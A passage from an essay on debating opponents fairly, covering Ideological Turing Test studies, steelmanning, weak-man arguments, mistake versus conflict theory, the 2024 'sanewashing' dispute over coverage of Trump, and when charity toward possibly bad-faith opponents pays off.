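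By this measure, about 71% of the impostors' reasons passed on veganism, 65% on Brexit and 54% on vaccines. The two sides of each dispute did about equally well. The researchers see high levels of mutual understanding in these results, though they leave open whether the pass rates are surprisingly good or bad.

The standard for passing was sometimes low. Non-vegans rated other non-vegans' reasons 4.49 on average, which the researchers rounded to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree". A vegan posing as a non-vegan could therefore pass by giving reasons that left non-vegans indifferent. Under a stricter standard, which required raters to agree or strongly agree, only 32% of the vegans' attempts passed, compared with 71% of the non-vegans' attempts to sound vegan.

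The researchers also edited the reasons before anyone rated them, putting them in the first person and cutting the insults. One participant had written that opponents of vaccines "are one of those idiots" who expect to become magnetic, but the raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me." This editing was sensible if the aim was to compare reasons, but it removed the most obvious sign that a writer despised the people they were imitating.

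People who passed thought better of their opponents, but how much better depends on how passing was measured. On veganism, 70% of those who passed the stricter test disagreed that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. On the other measure, the figures were 58% and 56%. People who said they often researched the subject or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass.

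In *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols describe their trial with American voters, the closest to Caplan's idea in size and method. They randomly assigned a party to each of 902 Democrats and Republicans and asked them to write at least 100 words explaining why they belonged to it, so about half were lying. Then 746 other people each read 16 statements and guessed which were real. The researchers paid bonuses for convincing statements and correct guesses.

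The readers did no better than chance, even with statements from people claiming to belong to their own party. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderates, and having friends on the other side made little or no difference. A statistical model got about 70% right, so the real and fake statements did differ in ways the readers missed. In May 2024 the researchers also gave 48 statements to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and it was even more likely than the human readers to judge them real. This doesn't show how well GPT-4 could write as either side.

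Imitating the other side in 100 words is weak evidence that Americans understand each other well. A reader pointed out that anyone can write "I am a Republican", and that a paragraph isn't very different unless someone can ask the writer questions. Subject and task probably matter too. The researchers mention a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare.

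### What a pass proves

Judges can reward style instead of understanding, as the Catholic with the webcomic discovered. For this reason, a commenter on a follow-up post by Caplan (2011) thought an ideological test should cover only whether someone understands the arguments, and that a convincing show of belief was irrelevant. Turing's test had to cover feelings and interests because he wanted to know whether a machine could have them at all. The commenter's limit is reasonable, but judges who have to guess who really holds a view will use any clue they can find, including style.

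A related complaint is that the test gives minorities an unfair advantage. One of Caplan's first readers, an American Jew, was sure of passing as a Christian far better than any Christian friend could pass as a Jew, because people in a minority grow up surrounded by the majority. If so, a good score may reflect where someone has lived more than how open-minded they are. Caplan's argument that he would win his bet also relies on exposure to the majority, since he had to learn its view to get his degree. Brand and colleagues looked for such an advantage among vegans and opponents of vaccines and didn't find one. But they asked only for lists of reasons, and the advantage may be larger when contestants have to know hymns, jokes and holidays.

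Some views are also easier to imitate than others. One reader suggested that a UFO enthusiast could pass as a sceptic by saying there has never been any good evidence, while a sceptic posing as an enthusiast would have to learn a collection of stories.

Noah Smith made the most hostile criticism of the test in 2014. He thinks people can pass it without understanding anything, because an ideology has a limited set of questions and stock answers. As an example, he copied an answer from an Austrian economics institute's website about the axiom that "humans act", on which that free-market school builds its theory. The answer made no sense to him, but he thought that if he reworded it a little, believers might well take him for one of them. He also cited the physicist Alan Sokal, who got a deliberately nonsensical paper into a cultural studies journal. A reader objected that the editors had said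 they accepted the paper because a physicist wrote it, which would mean Sokal hadn't passed as one of them.

Smith's bluff should work best when the questions are fixed. Another reader compared the test to a mathematics exam, where a professor can catch students who have memorised the proofs by changing the problem slightly. Caplan's hour of live questions would allow such changes. All the trials above used written answers, though Libresco had hoped to try chat logs, so Smith's criticism applies more to those trials than to Caplan's original proposal.

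Smith also worries about how people use the phrase. Almost nobody takes the test, so "you couldn't pass an Ideological Turing Test" usually means that an opponent should adopt the speaker's terms and premises before arguing. Smith thinks debates go better when both people argue in their own terms. He doesn't object to the test as a private reason to study the other side.

### What it costs

Davis defends steelmanning for the benefits of fixing any argument one comes across, and thinks the ITT is usually a waste of effort. In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, Davis admits to being unable to pass as a believer in Islam or in extrasensory perception, which is a real gap in Davis's knowledge of other people. But Davis already has strong reasons to think both are false, has limited time, and would rather study the world than other people's models of it. Davis also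 doesn't want critics to have to pass the ITT before criticizing, because that would make it harder for them to point out mistakes.

The argument is convincing as long as the aim is to find out whether something is true. One reader replied that the ITT is natural when people need to persuade or cooperate with a particular person, and that learning to think like someone very different had shown them parts of the world they hadn't seen. A diplomat negotiating with an Islamic government would need to take more interest in Islam than Davis does.

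Steelmanning has drawbacks too. Another reader of the same post named the main one, that it can mean spending time on something nobody believes or cares about. An example comes from a LessWrong post, *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity*, which starts from a claim that Rome's dole existed to display the city's wealth and honour the goddess Annona. A Roman who reads modern progressives charitably decides that welfare would please Annona. He ends up with a poor idea of what progressives think, an inflated idea of how many people share his religion, and the impression that he has considered an opposing view.

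A newly invented steelman is also untested. The post describes reading theories that the rapper Tupac Shakur is still alive and finding that they kind of made sense, which is weak evidence. An argument that still held up after its critics had replied and its defenders had answered them would be stronger evidence, and a new steelman hasn't been through that process. When people say that a writer's argument would work if recast in terms of consequences, the post asks where to find the recast version. If a specialist has published one, it is probably better than anything a reader could improvise. Someone who wants the best case for a minimum wage can look up what economists have written about monopsony, including the objections, instead of building it from an advocate's remark about "no downsides".

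One reader partly defended the Roman, arguing that although he has learned nothing about why a modern president would want more welfare, he has found a reason he might want it himself. If he really worships Annona, the reader said, he should be glad to know it. Another reader said that people can save steelmanning for questions that matter to them, because steelmanning every trivial argument is tedious.

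Asking people to restate what they have just heard is a simpler check than a full ITT. One of Caplan's commenters described debates organised by the writer Stewart Brand in which each speaker had to restate the opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction. This takes minutes and needs no impostors or voters, but it tests only whether someone has followed one argument, not whether they could produce the next one. Davis also asks for restatements, mostly from people who keep attacking straw men and seem to want something other than the truth. If they clearly don't want to try, Davis takes that as a reason to end the discussion.

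## Bad faith, group conflict and the limits of charity

When people argue about a group, they choose which of its members to answer as well as how to answer them. Whom they answer affects the other members too.

### Attacking the worst members of a group

Scott Alexander's *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014) begins with a quarrel on Tumblr. A user he calls Alice wrote that she hated people who frivolously diagnose themselves with autism. Another user, Beth, replied that she had diagnosed herself after careful research and that such remarks were hurtful. Alice hadn't attacked people like Beth, so Alexander wonders why Beth didn't just agree with her, and why Alice insulted Beth instead of explaining that she had meant someone else.

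Alexander answers that attacking a weak man can harm the rest of a group even if every word is true, because people think of a category through the members they consider typical. Most of us consider a sparrow a typical bird, but someone who had seen only ostriches and emus would find it strange. An American who associates religion with the bland Protestant church down the road may come to associate it with the Westboro Baptist Church, which pickets funerals. Alexander thinks this change takes someone most of the way to atheism. If a whole culture makes it, religious speakers have to start by explaining that they don't picket funerals.

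Alexander also describes an inoculation effect. After seeing a terrible argument for an idea defeated, people are more likely to doubt the idea even when they later hear a much better argument for it. He suspects that this is why atheists spend so much time on creationism, even though few of the believers they meet are creationists. He argues from examples and doesn't measure either effect.

Both effects give moderates a reason to defend people they dislike. Alexander imagines a Jew in tsarist Russia who keeps hearing remarks about a Jew who killed a child, or about greedy Jewish bankers. None of these remarks is about him, and he would look petty if he objected to any one of them. Then a neighbour who owes him money tells him to forget the debt, because everyone will side with a Christian against a Jew. Alexander calls such a build-up of remarks a superweapon. People who fear a superweapon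 have to resist it early, which can mean defending someone whose behaviour they deplore. Beth did this because she expected self-diagnosed autistic people to be accepted or rejected as a group. One reader concluded that few groups will ever control their own extremists.

Alexander thinks there is an equal and opposite problem. Suppose members of the Westboro church throw bricks through an atheist's window and picket the funerals of the atheist's friends. When the atheist asks for help, other believers object that talking about Westboro makes them all look bad. But the atheist only wants the bricks to stop and isn't trying to discredit religion. Alexander thinks victims have a right to complain about the people who hurt them, even if this unfairly damages others.

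A rule that critics must always discuss the best members of a group would silence people mistreated by its worst members. A cleaner whose employer illegally pays less than the minimum wage may well have an unusual employer, but it would be absurd to make the cleaner discuss well-run firms before complaining.

A reader called Adelene suggested that people who say "not all of us are like that" should also say what they are doing about the ones who are. Adelene had never seen anyone do this in arguments about men's behaviour, and thought the omission partly explained the phrase's bad reputation.

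### Mistake theory and conflict theory

An atheist who talks about Westboro may be worried about Westboro or trying to discredit religion, and may use the same words either way. Alexander's *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018) is about a broader version of this uncertainty, and its title refers to a distinction he borrowed from a commenter called no_bear_so_low. In mistake theory, political disagreement comes mainly from error about how to reach shared goals, while in conflict theory it comes mainly from opposed interests.

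In Alexander's deliberately exaggerated account, mistake theorists see themselves as doctors arguing over how to treat a patient, the state. They need debate because each may know something the others have missed. Conflict theorists see politics as war and think debate can do little more than clarify the sides. In their view, an employee can debate a raise with the boss, but the result will depend mostly on how much power each has.

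Mistake theorists and conflict theorists therefore approach the minimum wage differently. A mistake theorist points out that many studies find a higher minimum hurts the poor, and wants more research. A conflict theorist thinks it is obvious that farm labourers deserve more than $9 an hour when the chief executive makes $9 million. If someone presents slides showing that a raise would be a disaster, the conflict theorist suspects that the rich are funding the presentation.

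Charity is easier to justify if most disagreement comes from mistakes. Alexander says mistake theorists tend to assume that conflict theorists have simply never understood the principle of charity. He admits that he has assumed this himself and now thinks he was wrong to do so.

Alexander also thinks it would be wrong to steelman conflict theory. The magazine Jacobite had accused Marxists of ignoring the technical problems of designing a government. A steelmanner might answer for the Marxists with a polite essay arguing that conflict theory describes politics more accurately. Alexander thinks the real conflict theorist's answer was an article in The Baffler that called public choice theory, the economic study of how politicians and officials pursue their own interests, racist. The polite essay would turn conflict theory into another diagnosis of a shared problem, but conflict theorists deny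 that the problem is shared. Alexander sees a paradox here, because conflict theory rejects being engaged on its own terms, so anyone who manages to do so has already misunderstood it.

Days later Alexander published readers' objections in *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018). One Tumblr user wrote that even if he were a shill for the elite, the first priority would still be to prove his claims wrong, because showing who had paid him would achieve little if people still found his argument convincing. To explain why mistake theorists value free speech, Alexander had used the example of a hospital whose drug-company owner fires doctors for prescribing rival drugs. Another reader said this was about as clear a case for conflict theory as anyone could imagine.

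Alexander accepted both points but still saw a difference between people who choose a side through debate and people who debate because it helps the side they are already on. The distinction seems right, but a listener often can't tell which kind of person is speaking, and somebody has to answer the argument either way.

Other readers worried about how believing in conflict theory affects people. One called it a self-fulfilling prophecy, since people who treat their opponents as uncompromising enemies become uncompromising themselves. A Marxist reader made a similar objection to Alexander's own distinction, writing that once someone suspects an opponent of being a conflict theorist, they stop discussing the issue and begin to act like a conflict theorist too. Another reader thought people commonly use mistake theory with their own side and conflict theory with the other.

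### Whether self-interest explains politics

Alexander made a fuller case against conflict theory in *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist* (2025), which defines it more narrowly as the belief that political disagreements come from material conflict. His theoretical objection is that political campaigns have a free-rider problem, which leaves selfish people little reason to join. In his example, someone who earns $1 million a year would save $50,000 from a tax cut that a million rich people are already campaigning for. If joining them raised the chance of success by one in a million, it would be worth 5 cents. A selfish person would go to the beach instead and still get the tax cut if the others won.

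His main example is the deduction that let Americans subtract state and local taxes from their income when calculating federal tax. In 2017 the Trump administration capped it, and Alexander estimates that this cost well-paid professionals in high-tax states about 5% of their salaries. These people are influential in the media and the Democratic Party, so conflict theory predicts an uproar. But there were no protest marches, and the Democrats left the cap in place when they returned to power, because they thought it would look bad to cut their own taxes. Vaccines, in contrast, arouse enormous passion, although no large group benefits from being wrong about them.

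Alexander concludes that people mostly support positions that make them feel good about themselves and their side, but that they still believe what they say. Vaccine opponents study autism diagnosis rates and defend their conclusions in detail. He doubts that anyone would let their child catch measles just to annoy liberals. He calls this motivated reasoning and thinks strong enough evidence can overcome it.

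A LessWrong writer had earlier used history to defend conflict theory in a reply to the 2018 essay. The writer argues that mistake theorists can only start their work after conflict theorists have done most of the hard part. Nobody needed subtle policy analysis to see that slavery should end or that more people should have the vote, but powerful people resisted, and it took mass movements, and in America a civil war, to overcome them. It made sense to debate the details of minimum wages or affirmative action only after that. The writer thinks factory farming is still at the earlier stage. A reader objected that animals can't organise, so somebody will have to persuade the people who eat them.

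The free-rider argument doesn't really answer this. It shows that self-interest alone rarely gives one person a reason to join a campaign, but slaveholders and slaves had opposed interests regardless of why people campaigned. The tax example is also weaker than it looks, since people can lobby over a deduction without marching. Alexander does show that opponents are often sincere even when their motives are unflattering, which matters more for charity. A sincere opponent may change their mind, though probably not in response to an argument that humiliates them.

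### How charity can reward bad faith

Bad faith means arguing for a purpose other than the one professed, so refuting the stated reasons doesn't change the arguer's position. Suppose the owner of a restaurant chain opposes a higher minimum wage to protect the chain's profits, but talks only about unskilled workers losing their jobs. A charitable opponent removes an exaggeration from the argument and mentions a study that supports it, which gives the owner a more persuasive argument for the next meeting. If the opponent then refutes the improved version, the owner can switch to arguments about small businesses or inflation, because job losses were never the reason for opposing the increase. Henderson's worry about giving people rationalisations applies much more strongly here than to his sincere advocate.

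An appeal to charity can also protect a claim from criticism. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Bensinger says that "you're being uncharitable" is a common accusation in motte-and-bailey disputes, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one under criticism, and returns to the bold one when the critic has gone. For example, an advocate might tell a rally that a higher minimum wage has no downsides for anyone. When a critic mentions job losses, the advocate says that a charitable listener would have taken this to be about low-paid workers in general, then repeats the original claim at the next rally.

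Bensinger points out that an accusation of uncharitable reading works against any criticism that makes a conclusion sound absurd, on the grounds that the critic must have misread it. On Twitter, the accuser may not even need to say what the better reading is. Bensinger adds that in academic circles the accusation meets less resistance than calling someone a jerk, because it sounds like a criticism of content rather than tone.

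The accusation is sometimes fair, so critics can't ignore it. They can ask what the charitable reading is and then hold the speaker to it. This prevents the advocate at the rally from using the bolder version of the claim, without harming an honest speaker who put something badly.

### The dispute over "sanewashing"

During the 2024 American presidential campaign, critics accused news organisations of being far too charitable to Donald Trump. The Columbia Journalism Review traced the word "sanewashing" to a 2020 Reddit forum, where it meant making an idea more acceptable by playing down how radical it was, as with the slogan "defund the police". Parker Molloy popularised its use for coverage of Trump with *How the Media Sanitizes Trump’s Insanity* (2024), a column in The New Republic. Molloy argued that reporters quoted the coherent parts of rambling statements and so misled people who hadn't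 heard the rest. According to ABC News' *Sanewashing?* (2024), CNN had turned a rambling post about the "radical left" and "fake news" into a plain report that Trump had agreed to a debate.

The best-known case came from a speech on 5 September 2024. Someone asked Trump how he would make childcare affordable, and he gave a 374-word answer that digressed into taxes on foreign goods. The New York Times headlined its report with his plan for a government efficiency commission and mentioned the "jumbled and meandering answer" only in the 24th paragraph.

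Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, thought journalists had a "bias toward coherence". In his view, they reasoned that Trump couldn't be as incoherent as he sounded because a major party was about to nominate him. This resembles the principle of charity, which assumes that people usually make sense. In conversation, the speaker can correct an overly generous reading, but newspaper readers may never see the original remarks.

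Journalists at the Times rejected the charge. Times reporter Maggie Haberman said on NPR's *Fresh Air* in September 2024 that some stories should have been better, but that an "industry" of critics on the left described errors made on deadline as a conspiracy to help Trump. Molloy replied in *Media Criticism Isn’t a Shadowy Left-Wing "Industry," It’s a Necessary Watchdog* (2024) that the critics were just a few people who wanted journalism to be better. By then the two sides were arguing about each other's motives as well as the coverage.

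Joseph Kahn, executive editor of the New York Times, gave a better defence in an NPR interview, Michigan Public's *'New York Times' top editor answers critics* (2024). The interviewer complained that the Times had used the word "plan" for Trump's promise to free up housing by deporting immigrants, when it was only a slogan. Kahn said the paper had asked both campaigns for concrete proposals and had reported that there was extremely little evidence this one would work. Treating the proposal as a plan allowed the paper to test it, which is a good use of charity provided its findings appear as prominently as the promise.

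*The media has made Donald Trump look more coherent than he is* reports a computer analysis by Harrington, Chorazy and Graham of hundreds of articles about two of Trump's speeches. They found some evidence of sanewashing, but it wasn't consistent. Articles about the September speech largely ignored the childcare answer, while those about a rally in Pennsylvania were much more likely to cover his crude remark about the golfer Arnold Palmer. They suggest that sanewashing may simply be a by-product of journalists choosing what matters. The efficiency commission later became the Department of Government Efficiency, which helped to dismantle America's foreign aid agency, so the Times headline was arguably about the right thing. The researchers chose both speeches because critics had already complained about the coverage, so the results can't show how common sanewashing was.

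Quoting more can help. The 19th, a news website, printed the childcare answer almost in full and let readers judge it. But reporters still have to work out how to explain what Trump is trying to do. In *Normalizing Trump doesn't just fail readers* (2026), Dan Froomkin criticises a Times analysis that presented Trump's praise for North Korea's dictator as a signal that he wanted to resume negotiations. Froomkin calls the praise a "spiteful temper-tantrum". His less flattering interpretation is also a claim about Trump's motives, so it needs evidence too.

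### Davis's advice to assume bad faith

In *Assume Bad Faith* (2023), Zack M. Davis argues that people are too easily shocked by hidden motives. Davis defines bad faith as having real reasons that differ from one's apparent reasons. A uniformed soldier who shoots at the enemy means harm but acts in good faith, while one who waves a white flag before shooting acts in bad faith. By this definition bad faith is everywhere, because people constantly present what they want as good for everyone else, and often believe it is.

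Davis's evidence is that honest disagreements end quickly. If one friend thinks a concert is on Thursday and another sees on the website that it's on Friday, the first changes their mind at once. When a dispute about facts goes on for years, Davis infers that something other than honest disagreement is keeping it going. In one example, a factory owner wants to build on wetlands and an environmentalist wants to stop it. The regulator can protect birds but not wetlands, so the two argue about whether the factory's gas makes birds sad. Neither really cares about the answer, and their argument leaves everybody else more confused about the gas.

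Davis recommends that most people stick to the arguments and treat motives as off-topic, without assuming that they are pure. If the other person keeps evading a point, Davis recommends suggesting a specific motive, such as not wanting to admit a contradiction. The other person can answer that, whereas it's hard to know how to respond to a general accusation of "bad faith". This advice is more useful than the title suggests and would have improved the exchange between Haberman and Molloy.

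The claim about long disagreements is less convincing. A reader replied that people also disagree because they start with different assumptions about what is likely. Alexander describes the research on the minimum wage as a morass of conflicting studies, and two honest economists could easily disagree about it for years.

Another reader thought Davis had missed the purpose of assuming good faith. People in a conflict tend to exaggerate each other's offences and grow steadily more suspicious, and the rule reminds them that they may have misunderstood. Wikipedia asks its editors to assume good faith unless there is obvious evidence against it, but people misuse this rule as well. *Assume the assumption of good faith*, an essay by Wikipedia contributors, advises editors to think very carefully before citing the rule in a heated dispute, because the other editor may only appear to be assuming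 bad faith. Suspicion can also burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the newsletter *Why Do We Assume Everyone Is Speaking in Bad Faith?*, a writer complains that elaborate systems for stopping a minority of bad actors constrain everyone else.

### When charity is worth the risk

Whether to be charitable depends on the chance that an opponent is honest. Suppose, as an invented example, that charity gains 3 points with an honest opponent, because the listener learns something, and loses 2 with a dishonest one, who wastes the listener's time. Refusing to be charitable scores zero. If *p* is the probability that the opponent is honest, the average result of charity is 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2. On average, then, charity is better than refusing when the opponent is more than 40% likely to be honest.

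This calculation leaves out onlookers. If charity makes a dishonest speaker look respectable to a large audience, the loss might be 6 instead of 2, and charity would be worthwhile only if the chance that the speaker is honest exceeded 67%. But the audience might also trust a critic more for being fair, which would lower that threshold. Refusing charity can also do harm, since an honest person who is treated as a liar may stop listening or retaliate.

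It also assumes that the listener knows the odds, but people often misjudge motives. Suppose 80 of every 100 opponents are honest, and the listener judges 70% of each kind correctly. The listener will rightly suspect 14 of the 20 dishonest opponents, but will also wrongly suspect 24 of the 80 honest ones. Of the 38 suspects, 63% are honest, so on the original figures charity is still the better choice, even toward someone the listener suspects. If only 30 in 100 were honest, the same listener would suspect 58 people, of whom only 9 were honest, and would do better to refuse them charity.

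Finally, the calculation treats charity as all or nothing. Taking a dishonest opponent's words in the sense they evidently intended gives them very little they can use, unlike improving their argument.
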